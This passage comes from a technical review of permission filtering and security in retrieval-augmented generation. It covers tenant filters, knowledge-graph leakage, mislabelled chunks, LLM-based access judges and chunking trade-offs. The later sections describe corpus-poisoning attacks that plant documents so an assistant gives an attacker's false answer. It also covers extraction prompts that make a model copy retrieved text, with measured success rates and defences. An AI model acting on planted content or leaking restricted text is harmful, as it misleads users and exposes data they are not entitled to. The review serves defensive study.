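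They don't report recall either. They used pgvector 0.6.0, which can't fetch more candidates when a filter removes too many. If PostgreSQL used the vector index with its default settings, filtering for one tenant in 20 would leave about two rows for a query that asks for five.

### Facts shared in other conversations

For the largest test, in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Sibo Liu generated 10,000 fictional histories in which an assistant talks with several people, individually and in groups. Each remembered fact has a list of the people present when the assistant learned it. The assistant may use a private fact only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list.

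An unfiltered search put at least one forbidden item into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts (the text assembled for the model). Those contexts had five places each, and forbidden items filled an average of 2.7 of them. Two designs that checked the lists before ranking put no forbidden items into 200,000 contexts.

The forbidden items also displaced useful ones. Recall@5 for evidence that users were entitled to see was 0.674 without filtering and 0.972 with it. For one type of question, Liu varied the number of competing facts about other people. Recall for the unfiltered search fell from 0.974 with no competing facts to 0.616 with eight, while the filtered designs stayed at 0.974. Isolating each conversation is a simpler way to stop leaks, but it lowered recall to 0.740 because people lost access to facts they had heard in other conversations.

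A permission check can improve results for the people it restricts, at least where forbidden text competes closely with permitted text. Liu built the histories to contain that competition and limits the statistical claims to such histories. All searches in the main test used word matching, not embeddings. A company whose departments rarely write about the same things would see fewer leaks and a smaller gain in recall.

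Errors were far less common in the model's answers than in its contexts. With the unfiltered search, the model gave another person's fact instead of the right one in 7 of 9,984 answers, compared with none for the filtered designs. That count covers only one kind of error, and a model that has read a forbidden fact could still reveal it in response to a differently worded question.

### Why the published rates differ

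Researchers disagree about what counts as exposure. In a paper on authorization failures, Namboothiri lists "semantic overfetch" as a separate failure and argues that authorization must come before the system defines its candidate set. By that standard, fetching a forbidden chunk is a violation even if a filter deletes it afterward. In the memory study, Liu counted only what reached the model, so a post-filter scored zero for exposure.

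The measured rate depends on whether forbidden chunks are counted before or after filtering. If a system fetches 25 candidates and each independently has a 10% chance of being forbidden, 93% of queries will fetch at least one forbidden chunk. After a working post-filter, no query would return one.

| Study | Questions | Where the study counts forbidden text | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Similarity Search* | Test queries with simulated filter bugs | Results after the faulty filter | 0.2% |
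| Arceo and Narsing, artificial embeddings | Users asking about their own documents | Results of an unfiltered search | 52% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | Questions with competing facts about other people | Text given to the model, no filter | 82% |
| Arceo and Narsing, real embeddings | Users asking for another tenant's documents | Results of an unfiltered search | 98–100% |

None of these rates estimates how often a real company's assistant would leak. That depends on what its staff ask, how much its departments' documents overlap, and how often its filter breaks. The two studies that ran a working check on their main test questions both found zero forbidden items after the check.

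Counting leaks in the final answer would give different numbers again, and those numbers would depend on what is counted. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* includes a test of a guard that blocks copied runs of eight tokens. The guard reduced long verbatim copying to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. A study that searched the answers only for copied passages would have reported no leak.

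### Leaks through a knowledge graph

All the checks so far apply to a single search. Some systems then search a knowledge graph, which links documents to the people, companies and products they mention. Suppose the public payment policy and the finance director's memo name the same supplier. The buyer's search correctly returns the policy and leaves out the memo, but the system then looks up the supplier in the graph, follows its links to other documents, and adds the memo to the prompt.

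*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured retrieval of forbidden items in three collections. In each, the vector search applied a correct permission filter and leaked nothing on its own. The figures below are the share of queries that retrieved at least one forbidden item after the graph step ran without a permission check.

| Collection | Size | Queries with forbidden items |
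|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents, four tenants | 1,000 documents | 95% |
| Emails from the energy company Enron, five departments | 50,000 emails | 69.5% |
| Annual reports filed with the US securities regulator, 20 companies | 887 sections | 8.5% |

The rate rises with the density of links between documents. Colleagues at one company often mention the same people and projects, while annual reports from different companies share fewer names. The 95% rate comes from a graph with 15,514 links among 2,785 nodes, so another company's rate may be lower. The Enron figure is better evidence of the risk because the emails are real, although Thornton had to treat departments as tenants.

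Thornton also reports that the graph step amplified leakage by 160 to 194 times. This ratio depends on an arbitrary denominator of 0.1, which Thornton used in place of zero because the vector search leaked nothing. Multiplying the ratio by 0.1 gives 16 to 19 forbidden items per query, in a context of about 110 items. Thornton treats the absolute number as the main measure and the ratio as secondary.

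An attacker can increase leakage by planting documents. In one of Thornton's attacks, someone with an ordinary account adds 15 chunks that mention both their own department's systems and another department's. The software that builds the graph then links the two, and later searches can cross from one department to the other. But on the invented collection, ordinary questions already caused leaks 95% of the time, so planted documents could add little.

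Checking permissions again at every step through the graph reduced measured leakage to zero in all three collections and against all the attacks, with negligible delay. Thornton measured only the text given to the model, so the results don't show how much of it would have appeared in answers.

### Wrong and out-of-date labels

A permission check repeats any mistake in the labels it reads. Thornton assumes that the system assigns labels when a document arrives and that the uploader can't choose them, because an attacker who could forge a label would defeat the check. For random mistakes, Thornton reports that checking at every step still gave zero leakage with up to 5% of labels wrong.

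That zero is surprising. Without a check, each query retrieved about 17 forbidden items. If 5% of those items had wrong labels, and a third of those errors made the item look permitted, about a quarter of queries would retrieve at least one forbidden item even with the check. Zero would make sense if nearly all the errors made items look more restricted than they were, or if the scoring used the same faulty labels as the check, since the two would then always agree. A company with 5% of its labels wrong should not expect zero leaks on this evidence.

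Ranking can make a small labelling error much worse. In the collection with 100 documents per tenant, someone might mislabel five engineering documents as open to finance. When a finance user asks about engineering, pre-filtering would leave the 100 finance documents and the five mislabelled ones. Those five would probably take all five places in the results, because they are the only permitted documents about engineering. An error in 5% of one tenant's labels would then give a leakage rate close to 100% on these probes.

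Post-filtering would leak somewhat less here. If the system fetched the 25 nearest chunks and all came from engineering, at least one of the five mislabelled documents would be among them 77% of the time. This figure is calculated, not measured. It is also not an argument for post-filtering, which leaks less here only because it finds less of everything, including permitted text. The result does mean that a tenant's average labelling accuracy is a poor measure of its risk, because a single mislabelled file on a subject that outsiders ask about may turn up repeatedly.

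Labels also go out of date. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's description in one table and its embedding in another table of the same database, and no gap when one transaction updated both. A company that copies permissions into its search index once a night would have a gap of up to 24 hours, during which someone who had lost access could still retrieve the text.

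How a document's label identifies permitted users affects how much work it takes to change their access. The example query in *Beyond Similarity Search* checks a list of permitted users stored with each document, so if an accountant moves from finance to purchasing, the company has to edit the list on every finance document. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the label can name a team or role instead, and the server looks up the user's current teams and roles for every query. One change in the login system then removes the accountant's access to all documents labeled for the finance team. The label still has to change when the document's status does, for example when a draft merger agreement replaces a harmless file of the same name.

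Summaries need their own access labels. Liu's rule lets people read a summary only if they may read every source, so a note that combines a finance memo and a purchasing policy goes only to people who may read both. In a small matched test, this rule left all eight derived notes readable by at least one person, while a rule that suppressed every note built from mixed sources left none. Liu's system also treats a conversation as public and uses only public facts when it can't identify everyone present. If it confidently identifies the wrong person, however, it will apply the wrong permissions.

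*Protection Is Not One Event* describes research on vectors that a database has marked as deleted but not yet removed from its HNSW graph. Until the database rebuilt the graph, someone with access to the index could partly reconstruct the text from these vectors. Ordinary users don't have that access, so the risk comes mainly from stolen backups and dishonest administrators.

### A language model as the permission filter

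Keeping labels correct takes work, so some designers have asked whether a language model could judge access from a description of each role. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues built such a system in *ARBITER* (2025). A model first decides which roles might ask the question and blocks it if the user's role isn't among them. The system adds the role to the search query to steer the ranking. Another model checks the draft answer against the retrieved text, and then the first model decides whether the user's role should see the answer.

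They tested it on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each character class may use only certain spells. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. The comparison was a static filter, which matched the user's role exactly against the labels on each spell. Lorenzo and colleagues scored both with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of blocked questions that deserved it) and recall (the share of forbidden questions blocked):

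F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model scored 0.89 and the worst 0.83, while the static filter scored 0.93 or 0.94 depending on which model wrote the answers. The researchers describe the models' scores as close to those of traditional methods. The table shows the gap as counts of mistakes instead. These counts are approximate because they are calculated from the researchers' precision and recall figures for the best model, Qwen2.5-14B. The last row shows a system that refuses every question.

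| Filter | Forbidden questions answered, of 261 | Permitted questions refused, of 128 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 23 | 35 | 0.89 |
| Static filter | 5 | 32 | 0.93 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 128 | 0.80 |

ARBITER let through between four and five times as many forbidden questions as the static filter, and it refused slightly more permitted ones. Most of this difference is lost in the F1 score, which averages the two kinds of mistake. A useless system that refuses every question would still have an F1 of 0.80, only a little below ARBITER's lowest score.

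The comparison may overstate ARBITER's advantage over the static filter. Dungeons & Dragons is a popular game, and the models had learned about its spells in training. In some of the static filter's failures, it correctly withheld a document but the model answered from memory. ARBITER could catch those answers at its last stage, which the static filter lacked. A model is unlikely to have memorized a company's private memo, so the static filter would have fewer of these failures in an office.

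Qwen2.5-14B blocked only 60% of forbidden questions when it checked just the question, and 91% when it also checked the answer. One reason may be that many questions are normal for several roles. For example, nothing in the buyer's question about supplier invoices indicates that the memo is forbidden.

Lorenzo and colleagues used small models because they wanted a system that companies could run on their own computers. The three models whose size they give have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to infer a rule that the company could have written down. Lorenzo and colleagues say the remaining errors may be unacceptable for classified or tightly regulated documents. A model is easier to justify as a second check after a static filter, where it can catch answers drawn from the model's memory.

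### Similarity cut-offs

ARBITER and its static comparison both dropped any document whose similarity to the question was below 0.5, a value the researchers chose by trial to reduce leaks. A cut-off can help against a vague request such as "repeat everything you have", which no document matches closely, but not against a precise question about a forbidden document.

The cut-off also removed documents that users needed. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the static filter's mistakes to this and to answers from the model's memory. Memory can explain why some forbidden questions were answered, but not why some permitted questions went unanswered. The static filter failed on roughly 21 to 39 of the 128 permitted questions, depending on which of the four models was used. The cut-off was the same for every model, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it probably caused a good part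 of these failures.

An earlier experiment, by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, shows more clearly how filtering affects answer quality. They dropped passages whose distance from the question fell outside a chosen range, so that the model would have less text to copy. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that copying fell, but so did the quality of the answers. Their ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order, dropped from 0.39 to 0.13. ROUGE-L penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, but a fall of two-thirds is too large to be explained by phrasing alone. A looser cut-off would reduce answer quality less but let more text through.

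## Experiments on chunk size and chunk boundaries

People set permissions on documents, but a search returns chunks, and a badly placed chunk boundary can separate a sentence from its label or warning. The following invented note has six sentences, one of which is confidential.

| No. | Sentence | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers send their invoices to the purchasing desk. | everyone |
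| 2 | We pay each invoice within 30 days. | everyone |
| 3 | This does not apply to Harlow Ltd, whose invoices are in dispute. | everyone |
| 4 | The next sentence is for finance staff only. | everyone |
| 5 | We expect to settle with Harlow for €40,000. | finance staff |
| 6 | Staff can check an invoice's status on the intranet. | everyone |

Suppose the indexing software puts two sentences in each chunk. The 30-day rule and the exception for Harlow are then in different chunks, so a search may return the rule alone, and the assistant may promise to pay Harlow within 30 days. The notice in sentence 4 ends one chunk and the settlement figure begins the next. That chunk also contains harmless advice about the intranet, and nothing in its text marks the figure as confidential. A buyer checking an invoice could retrieve it by accident.

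Suppose each chunk holds up to three sentences and overlaps its neighbour by one, so that the chunks cover sentences 1–3, 3–5 and 5–6. The rule stays with its exception, and the notice stays with the figure in the middle chunk. But the overlap also copies the figure into the last chunk, again without the notice. If someone restricts only the middle chunk, the copy in the last chunk stays open to everyone.

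### Which label a chunk should get

The safe rule is that a chunk takes the strictest label of its parts. If R(s) is the set of people who may read sentence s, then the people who may read chunk c are those who belong to every one of these sets:

R(c) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

For the chunk with sentences 5 and 6, that leaves finance staff. Liu's rule for summaries in the memory study works the same way.

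Trust follows a similar rule. If a chunk of company policy quotes a supplier's email, the chunk is only as trustworthy as the email. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks), gives combined data the stricter confidentiality label and the lower integrity label. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agents' memory, traces the integrity rule to a 1977 policy under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted. Both designs have to label text that a model has rewritten. Chunks are easier to label because the indexing software copies them and can record where each sentence came from.

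The drawback is that combining text can only make labels stricter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a well-known consequence, label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. *AgentKernel* (2026) tries to avoid this in agents' memory by working out which source passages support each remembered item and labelling the items separately. A search system could similarly store a label for each sentence and delete the forbidden sentences from a chunk before building the prompt, but someone would still have to decide where each label starts and stops.

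Commercial software can copy a document's label to its chunks. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search describes a preview feature that reads each document's sensitivity label during indexing and enforces it when someone searches. In a sample configuration, Microsoft uses one line of settings to copy the label to every chunk and leaves the parent document out of the index. If a developer forgot that line, the chunks would have no label, and the filter would need to deny everyone access to them. A Microsoft engineering post (2026) describes storing the permitted users and groups in each chunk's record.

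Copying a document's label to its chunks satisfies the strictest-label rule only if that label is as strict as the document's most sensitive sentence requires. If someone marked the six-sentence note "everyone", all of its chunks would be open to everyone. Sentence 4 wouldn't prevent this, since the filter checks labels, not the text. If someone marked the note "finance staff", the buyer would lose access to the 30-day rule. A company can avoid both problems by splitting the document wherever the permissions change before cutting the parts to length.

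Some chunking methods already follow a document's structure to improve retrieval. *TechRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions about technical literature, never lets a chunk cross from one section into another. This would keep confidential text out of public chunks if a document's authors put that text in its own section. The method in *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) puts the full chain of headings above each chunk, so a heading such as "For finance staff only" would appear in every chunk below it. That might help a reviewer notice a missing label, but the filter still needs the label. The method would also copy a confidential heading, such as "Planned redundancies", into every chunk of its section.

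### Chunk size and accuracy

Longer chunks separate fewer warnings from their claims, but they also mix restricted and unrestricted sentences more often. The values in the table below are calculated, assuming that sentences are 20 tokens long, that 2% of them are restricted and scattered at random, and that a claim and its warning together take up 60 tokens.

| Chunk length in tokens | Chunks with at least one restricted sentence | Chance that a cut falls inside the claim and warning |
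|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 59% |
| 400 | 33% | 15% |
| 800 | 55% | 7% |

Under the strictest-label rule, 800-token chunks would make more than half of this collection unavailable to ordinary staff, even though only one sentence in 50 is confidential. In real collections, confidential sentences tend to cluster, so the unavailable share would usually be smaller.

Overlap between chunks helps keep warnings with the claims they apply to. In the example, an overlap of 60 tokens would keep the claim and the warning together in at least one chunk. But a neighbouring chunk might still contain the claim alone, and the search might return that one.

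Designers can choose chunk size fairly freely without losing much accuracy. In its 2024 evaluation, Chroma asked 472 questions about five text collections and retrieved five chunks per question. It measured recall and precision by counting tokens instead of chunks. These are its results for fixed-length chunks with an OpenAI embedding model.

| Chunk length in tokens | Overlap in tokens | Recall | Precision |
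|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 87.9% | 1.4% |
| 400 | 200 | 88.6% | 2.7% |
| 400 | 0 | 89.2% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0 | 87.0% | 5.2% |

The differences in recall are small enough to be chance. Since the search always returned five chunks, the 200-token chunks achieved about the same recall as the 800-token ones with a quarter of the text. The first row shows OpenAI's default setting for file search at the time, with which 98.6% of the retrieved tokens were irrelevant to the question. Those irrelevant tokens may include a restricted sentence or a planted instruction.

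The evidence on overlap is mixed. When Chroma switched to a smaller embedding model, overlapping 250-token chunks by half raised recall from 77.1% to 82.4%. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that overlap added indexing work with no measurable benefit. The search method may explain the disagreement, since Bennani used SPLADE, a learned form of word matching. If a company tests overlap on its own documents and finds that it makes no difference, dropping it also removes the extra copies of restricted sentences. Bennani also found that answers got worse once the context exceeded about 2,500 tokens, which five 800-token chunks would do.

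*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 chunking methods across six subject areas and five embedding models. Methods that follow a document's structure or adapt to its content often did better than fixed-length chunking. Chunks that follow section boundaries also help security because they are less likely to combine text with different labels.

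Preparing documents for indexing can also delete text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test with chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, in which the software discarded any fragment shorter than about 20 tokens. Before running any search, the researchers recorded whether each correct answer remained after this step. A company could run the same check on its warnings, because such a rule could delete a short one like "Do not use after March" if it were left over at the end of a document.

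### Chunk size and leakage

Chunk size also affects how much stored text a user can make the model copy. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) indexed 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles, sent 230 questions, each with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text, and measured how many characters the model reproduced. To test chunk size, they used Mistral-Instruct-7b, a small open model, and retrieved one, two, four or eight chunks of various lengths.

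The model copied more text when the chunks were longer and when there were more of them. The total amount of text doesn't fully explain this, because the model copied significantly more from one chunk of 4,096 tokens than from eight chunks of 512, which add up to the same length. It also copied more when chunks ended only at the ends of sentences. Qi and colleagues suggest that coherent text is easier for a model to copy. When a chunk stopped in mid-sentence, the model tended to make up a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk.

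Cutting chunks at sentence ends keeps warnings readable but makes bulk copying easier. The number of characters copied is a crude measure of harm, because one long chunk comes from a single document, while eight short chunks may expose eight documents. If the permission filter works, the model can copy only text that the user is already allowed to read. Easier copying therefore matters most for collections that users may consult but not reproduce, such as a licensed library.

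*ALDEN* (2026), a study of an extraction attack, varied the number of retrieved chunks from one to nine on a health dataset, and the attack recovered more private text as the number rose. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) varied how much private content was available to an agent. Leakage didn't rise steadily with the amount, and the effect depended heavily on which provider's model the agent used. Neither test isolated chunk length, so the most direct evidence is still a 2024 experiment on one small model, which would be a weak basis for choosing a chunk size.

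### Planted documents after cutting and reranking

Chunking can also split text that an attacker has planted. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the searched collection to change what the system retrieves or answers. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that most earlier tests were too simple because they indexed whole documents and left out the reranker.

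Nie and colleagues tested three published attacks and one of their own on three sets of questions, with six language models writing the answers. They measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Each range below covers all the models and question sets.

| Attack | Success with retrieval alone | Success with chunking and reranking |
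|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| New chunk-aware attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The published attacks also reduced ordinary accuracy much less in the fuller system. On one question set, GPT-4o answered 45% of questions correctly without an attack, 40% under PoisonedRAG and 14% under the chunk-aware attack.

Nie and colleagues explain the older attacks' failure by what they call retrieval granularity mismatch. An attacker tunes a document as a whole to resemble the question, but the system ranks the document's chunks, and each chunk may contain only part of what made the document similar. They measure the loss with a signal retention rate:

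signal retention rate = highest s(q, c) among the chunks c of document D / s(q, D)

Here s is the retriever's similarity score and q is the question. If a planted document scores 0.80 as a whole and its best chunk scores 0.28, the rate is 0.28/0.80 = 0.35. The rate exceeds 1 if a chunk scores higher than the whole document.

They calculated the rate for 100 planted documents per attack. With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 for Joint-GCG and 0.34 for The RAG Paradox, compared with 0.81 for the chunk-aware attack. According to Nie and colleagues, rerankers reliably select a chunk once the rate reaches about 0.70. At this chunk size, 93% of the chunk-aware attack's documents reached that level, while none of the older attacks' documents did.

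The chunk-aware attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the target system splits its documents, so chunking is not a dependable defence. It only stops attackers who haven't planned for it. Nie and colleagues also tested the new attack against four published defences, and it still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time.

#### Early and late chunking

In early chunking, the usual method, the software splits the document into chunks and embeds each one separately. In late chunking, the embedding model first processes the whole document and produces a vector for each token that reflects the surrounding text. The software then groups these vectors by chunk and combines each group into one embedding.

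Nie and colleagues tested their own attack with both methods. The figures below are for GPT-4o on one question set, averaged over six combinations of retriever and reranker.

| Chunk length in characters | Success with early chunking | Success with late chunking |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 82% | 72% |
| 256 | 86% | 82% |
| 512 | 92% | 90% |

Late chunking lowered the attack's success, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the rest of the document diluting the planted passage. But the reduction shrank from ten percentage points to two as chunks grew, so it may be negligible at ordinary lengths. They didn't report results for the older attacks with late chunking. It might help those attacks, since each chunk's embedding would then reflect some of the whole document's similarity to the question.

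Late chunking also complicates the rule for labels. In the six-sentence note, the embedding of the public advice about the intranet would depend slightly on the confidential sentence before it. If a buyer searched for a settlement with Harlow, the public chunk might rank higher than it would if embedded alone. The buyer would learn very little from this, but a company that applied the strictest-label rule to embeddings as well as text would have to restrict every chunk of the document.

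#### Problems with the comparison

The chunks in these tests are very short. In English, 512 characters is about 130 tokens, and 128 characters is about 20 words. OpenAI's 800-token default in 2024 was roughly 3,200 characters, and *TechRAG* aims for about 3,500. A planted document shorter than one chunk stays in one piece, so its signal retention rate is exactly 1. The older attacks may therefore work better against ordinary systems than the 12–37% suggests.

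The main comparison also adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't separate their effects. Nie and colleagues don't state the chunk size for this comparison, but the chunk-aware attack's success rate there is close to its result at 512 characters and well above its result at 128. At 512 characters, the older attacks' signal retention rates were around 0.7, close to the level at which rerankers are supposed to select a chunk. If the main comparison used that size, fragmentation alone is unlikely to have cut the older attacks' success to 12–37%, and the rerankers may have caused most of the drop.

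Some of the retention rates are surprisingly low. None of the 100 PoisonedRAG documents kept 70% of its similarity, even though these documents include the target question. A 50-character question would fall entirely within one 128-character chunk about 62% of the time, and that chunk should be very similar to the question.

The text also misreports which part of the new attack matters most. Nie and colleagues removed its components one at a time, and their table shows that the success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92.2% to 55.8% without the component aimed at the reranker and to 43.4% without the one that keeps each chunk coherent. They nevertheless concluded that the reranker component was the most important. In a separate test, reducing that component to a quarter of its normal weight gave 45.3%, a lower rate than removing it completely, which makes the components' relative importance even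 less clear. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on this paper to decide which stage to defend.

None of these problems makes chunking a good defence. The chunk-aware attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every chunking configuration that Nie and colleagues reported.

### Fragments and masks as deliberate defences

With ordinary chunking, an attacker needs to get only one chunk retrieved. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences that target documents whose relevance depends on a small part of their text.

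RAGPart divides each document into fragments and embeds them separately. With five fragments, there are ten possible groups of three. RAGPart averages the embeddings in each group, runs a separate search for each grouping, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. A legitimate document's fragments usually resemble one another, so most of its averages still match a relevant question. If an attacker plants a phrase in one fragment, averaging that fragment's embedding with two others reduces the phrase's influence.

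Suppose an attacker's text occupies two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten groups contain at least one planted fragment, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a group with just one planted fragment is harmless, so only three groups are bad, short of a majority. If the system joined the raw fragments before embedding them, a single planted fragment could spoil a group, and nine of the ten would be bad. The argument therefore depends on averaging being strong enough to make a single planted fragment harmless, which has to be tested by experiment.

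RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, then hides one short stretch of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the documents again, which should undo most of the gain from adding a few words to an irrelevant document to lift it into the results.

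Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on 512 questions, using two collections, four retrievers and four kinds of attack. For each question, they altered three irrelevant documents so that a search would find them. Their "attack success rate" is the share of questions for which at least one poisoned document enters the top k. Because it measures retrieval rather than answers, "exposure" is a clearer name. Exposure ranged from 10% to 95% without a defence and from 0% to 15% with either defence.

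The defences also removed legitimate documents. The share of questions for which the search found at least one relevant document fell by 16 to 37 percentage points with RAGPart and by 9 to 20 with RAGMask, although Pathmanathan and colleagues say that both preserve ordinary performance. In one of the worst cases, the share dropped from 55% to 18%.

Adjusting RAGMask's settings can considerably reduce this drawback. In another test on financial questions, Pathmanathan and colleagues varied the threshold and the length of the hidden stretch of text against an attack that rewrites the planted document in natural language.

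| Setting | Questions with a relevant document found | Questions with a poisoned document found |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| Threshold 0.01, 10 tokens hidden | 66% | 7% |
| Threshold 0.05, 10 tokens hidden | 73% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.05, 25 tokens hidden | 71% | 9% |
| Threshold 0.1, 10 tokens hidden | 74% | 49% |

Hiding 25 tokens at a time with a threshold of 0.05 lowered ordinary performance by three points and removed about nine-tenths of the exposure. This trade-off is much better than the one in the main results, but it comes from one collection and one attack. RAGMask also needs more computation for every question. If the search returns 20 candidates of 500 tokens each and RAGMask hides 10 tokens at a time, it has to compute 1,000 extra embeddings. RAGPart computes its extra embeddings in advance, but in the example above it stores and searches ten sets of embeddings.

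Both defences can fail when the false document is itself relevant. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. The whole document is on topic, so it has no odd fragment to dilute or added phrase to remove. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch such a document, because retrievers encode what a text is about and not whether it is true. The supplier's email about paying invoices within 7 days is another example. The documents in Nie and colleagues' chunk-aware attack, which give the false answer in self-contained passages, are probably also of this kind, but the attack wasn't tested against RAGPart or RAGMask in their study.

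## Experiments with documents written to rank highly

A search system computes a chunk's score from the text of the question and the text of the chunk, so anyone who can add a document controls one of the two inputs. The purchasing department wrote its payment policy in its own vocabulary before anyone asked about it, but an attacker can start from the question and reuse its words, which raises both the BM25 score and the embedding similarity. Web search engines also use signals from outside the page, such as the site's reputation, but a company's own index may have only the text.

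### Five planted texts among millions

Data poisoning makes up 28.4% of the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues counted, more than any other topic. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) described what they call the first attack of this kind. They gave each planted text two parts, one to bring it close to the question and one to support a false answer.

The researchers used three public question sets, with collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per set, they chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to the collection. The system retrieved five passages per question. In the main test, the attacker couldn't read the collection or send queries to the retriever or the language model.

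With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Before the attack, it had answered 70% to 83% correctly. The success rates were similar when the attacker had access to the retriever's internals, at 97%, 94% and 90%.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part separately. The table shows, for two of the question sets, how many of the five places the planted texts took and how often the attack succeeded.

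| Planted text | Natural Questions: places taken | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: places taken | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

A text that only repeats the question ranks highly but rarely misleads anyone. On HotpotQA, however, a plain false paragraph ranked highly without tuning, simply because it was about the subject.

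These success rates come from an extreme case. The system retrieved only five passages, and nearly all of them were planted, so the model had almost no genuine text to read. When the system retrieved 50 passages, the five planted texts made up about a tenth of the prompt and success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high for such a small share. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

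Ordinary testing would probably miss the planted texts. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of those questions, and the texts changed none of the answers.

PoisonedRAG did much worse in Nie and colleagues' tests, but the chunking used there may matter less in ordinary systems. Zou and colleagues set the false claim's length to about 30 words, so the whole planted text would fit in one ordinary chunk.

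### What five documents do to a ranking

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured only retrieval, without a language model. They used 300 questions from SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, and 323 from NFCorpus, which has 3,633 documents on nutrition and medicine. For each question they added five documents, each containing the question and some further text. These five made up 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus.

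The table gives results for a hybrid of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older way of computing embeddings from the words documents share. Exposure here is measured within the top ten and counts only documents planted for the question being asked.

| Measure | SciFact, clean | SciFact, attacked | NFCorpus, clean | NFCorpus, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.267 | 0.160 |
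| Exposure | 0% | 100% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Planted documents in the top ten, average | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 4.22 |
| Questions with a relevant document in the top ten | 66.3% | 54.7% | 62.2% | 55.1% |

A more modern retriever gave no protection. Sung and colleagues repeated the test with BGE-small, a pretrained embedding model with 33 million parameters, using documents that contained only the question. Exposure was 100% on both collections, and nDCG fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus.

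The five planted documents among 5,000 were all about the question under test, so they had more effect than five random bad documents, which would rarely matter. Even one planted document was enough for 100% exposure on SciFact with the hybrid search. Adding more mainly pushed the honest documents further down the ranking, and nDCG fell from 0.328 with one planted document to 0.232 with three and 0.183 with five.

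Most of the fall in nDCG would be expected if the planted documents took the first five places and left the other documents in order. A relevant document that moves from first place to sixth contributes 0.36 instead of 1, a loss of 64%. On SciFact, nDCG fell by 61.5% for BM25 and 62% for BGE-small. The relevant documents often stayed in the top ten, but a system that passes only five chunks to its model would lose nearly all of them.

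#### Safe retrieval

Sung and colleagues combine evidence and exposure in a strict measure called safe retrieval reliability. For each question q,

S(q) = 1 if the top ten contain at least one relevant document and no planted document, and 0 otherwise

Average S(q) fell from 66.3% to zero on SciFact and from 62.2% to 0.6% on NFCorpus. The system might still answer some questions correctly with a score near zero, so Sung and colleagues also divided the attacked questions into four groups.

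| Top ten results contain | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and planted documents | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Relevant documents only | 0% | 0.6% |
| Planted documents but no relevant ones | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 8.4% |

The third row overstates the damage from the attack, because the clean search had already found no relevant document for 33.7% of SciFact questions and 37.8% of NFCorpus questions. The attack pushed all the relevant documents out of the top ten for a further 11.6% and 7.1%. Some of the failures in the clean search may not be real, since the collections' relevance labels are incomplete.

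However, questions in the first row are not safe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, small models were much more easily misled when the false passage came before the true one, and the planted documents in Sung and colleagues' test usually came first.

#### Many targets at once

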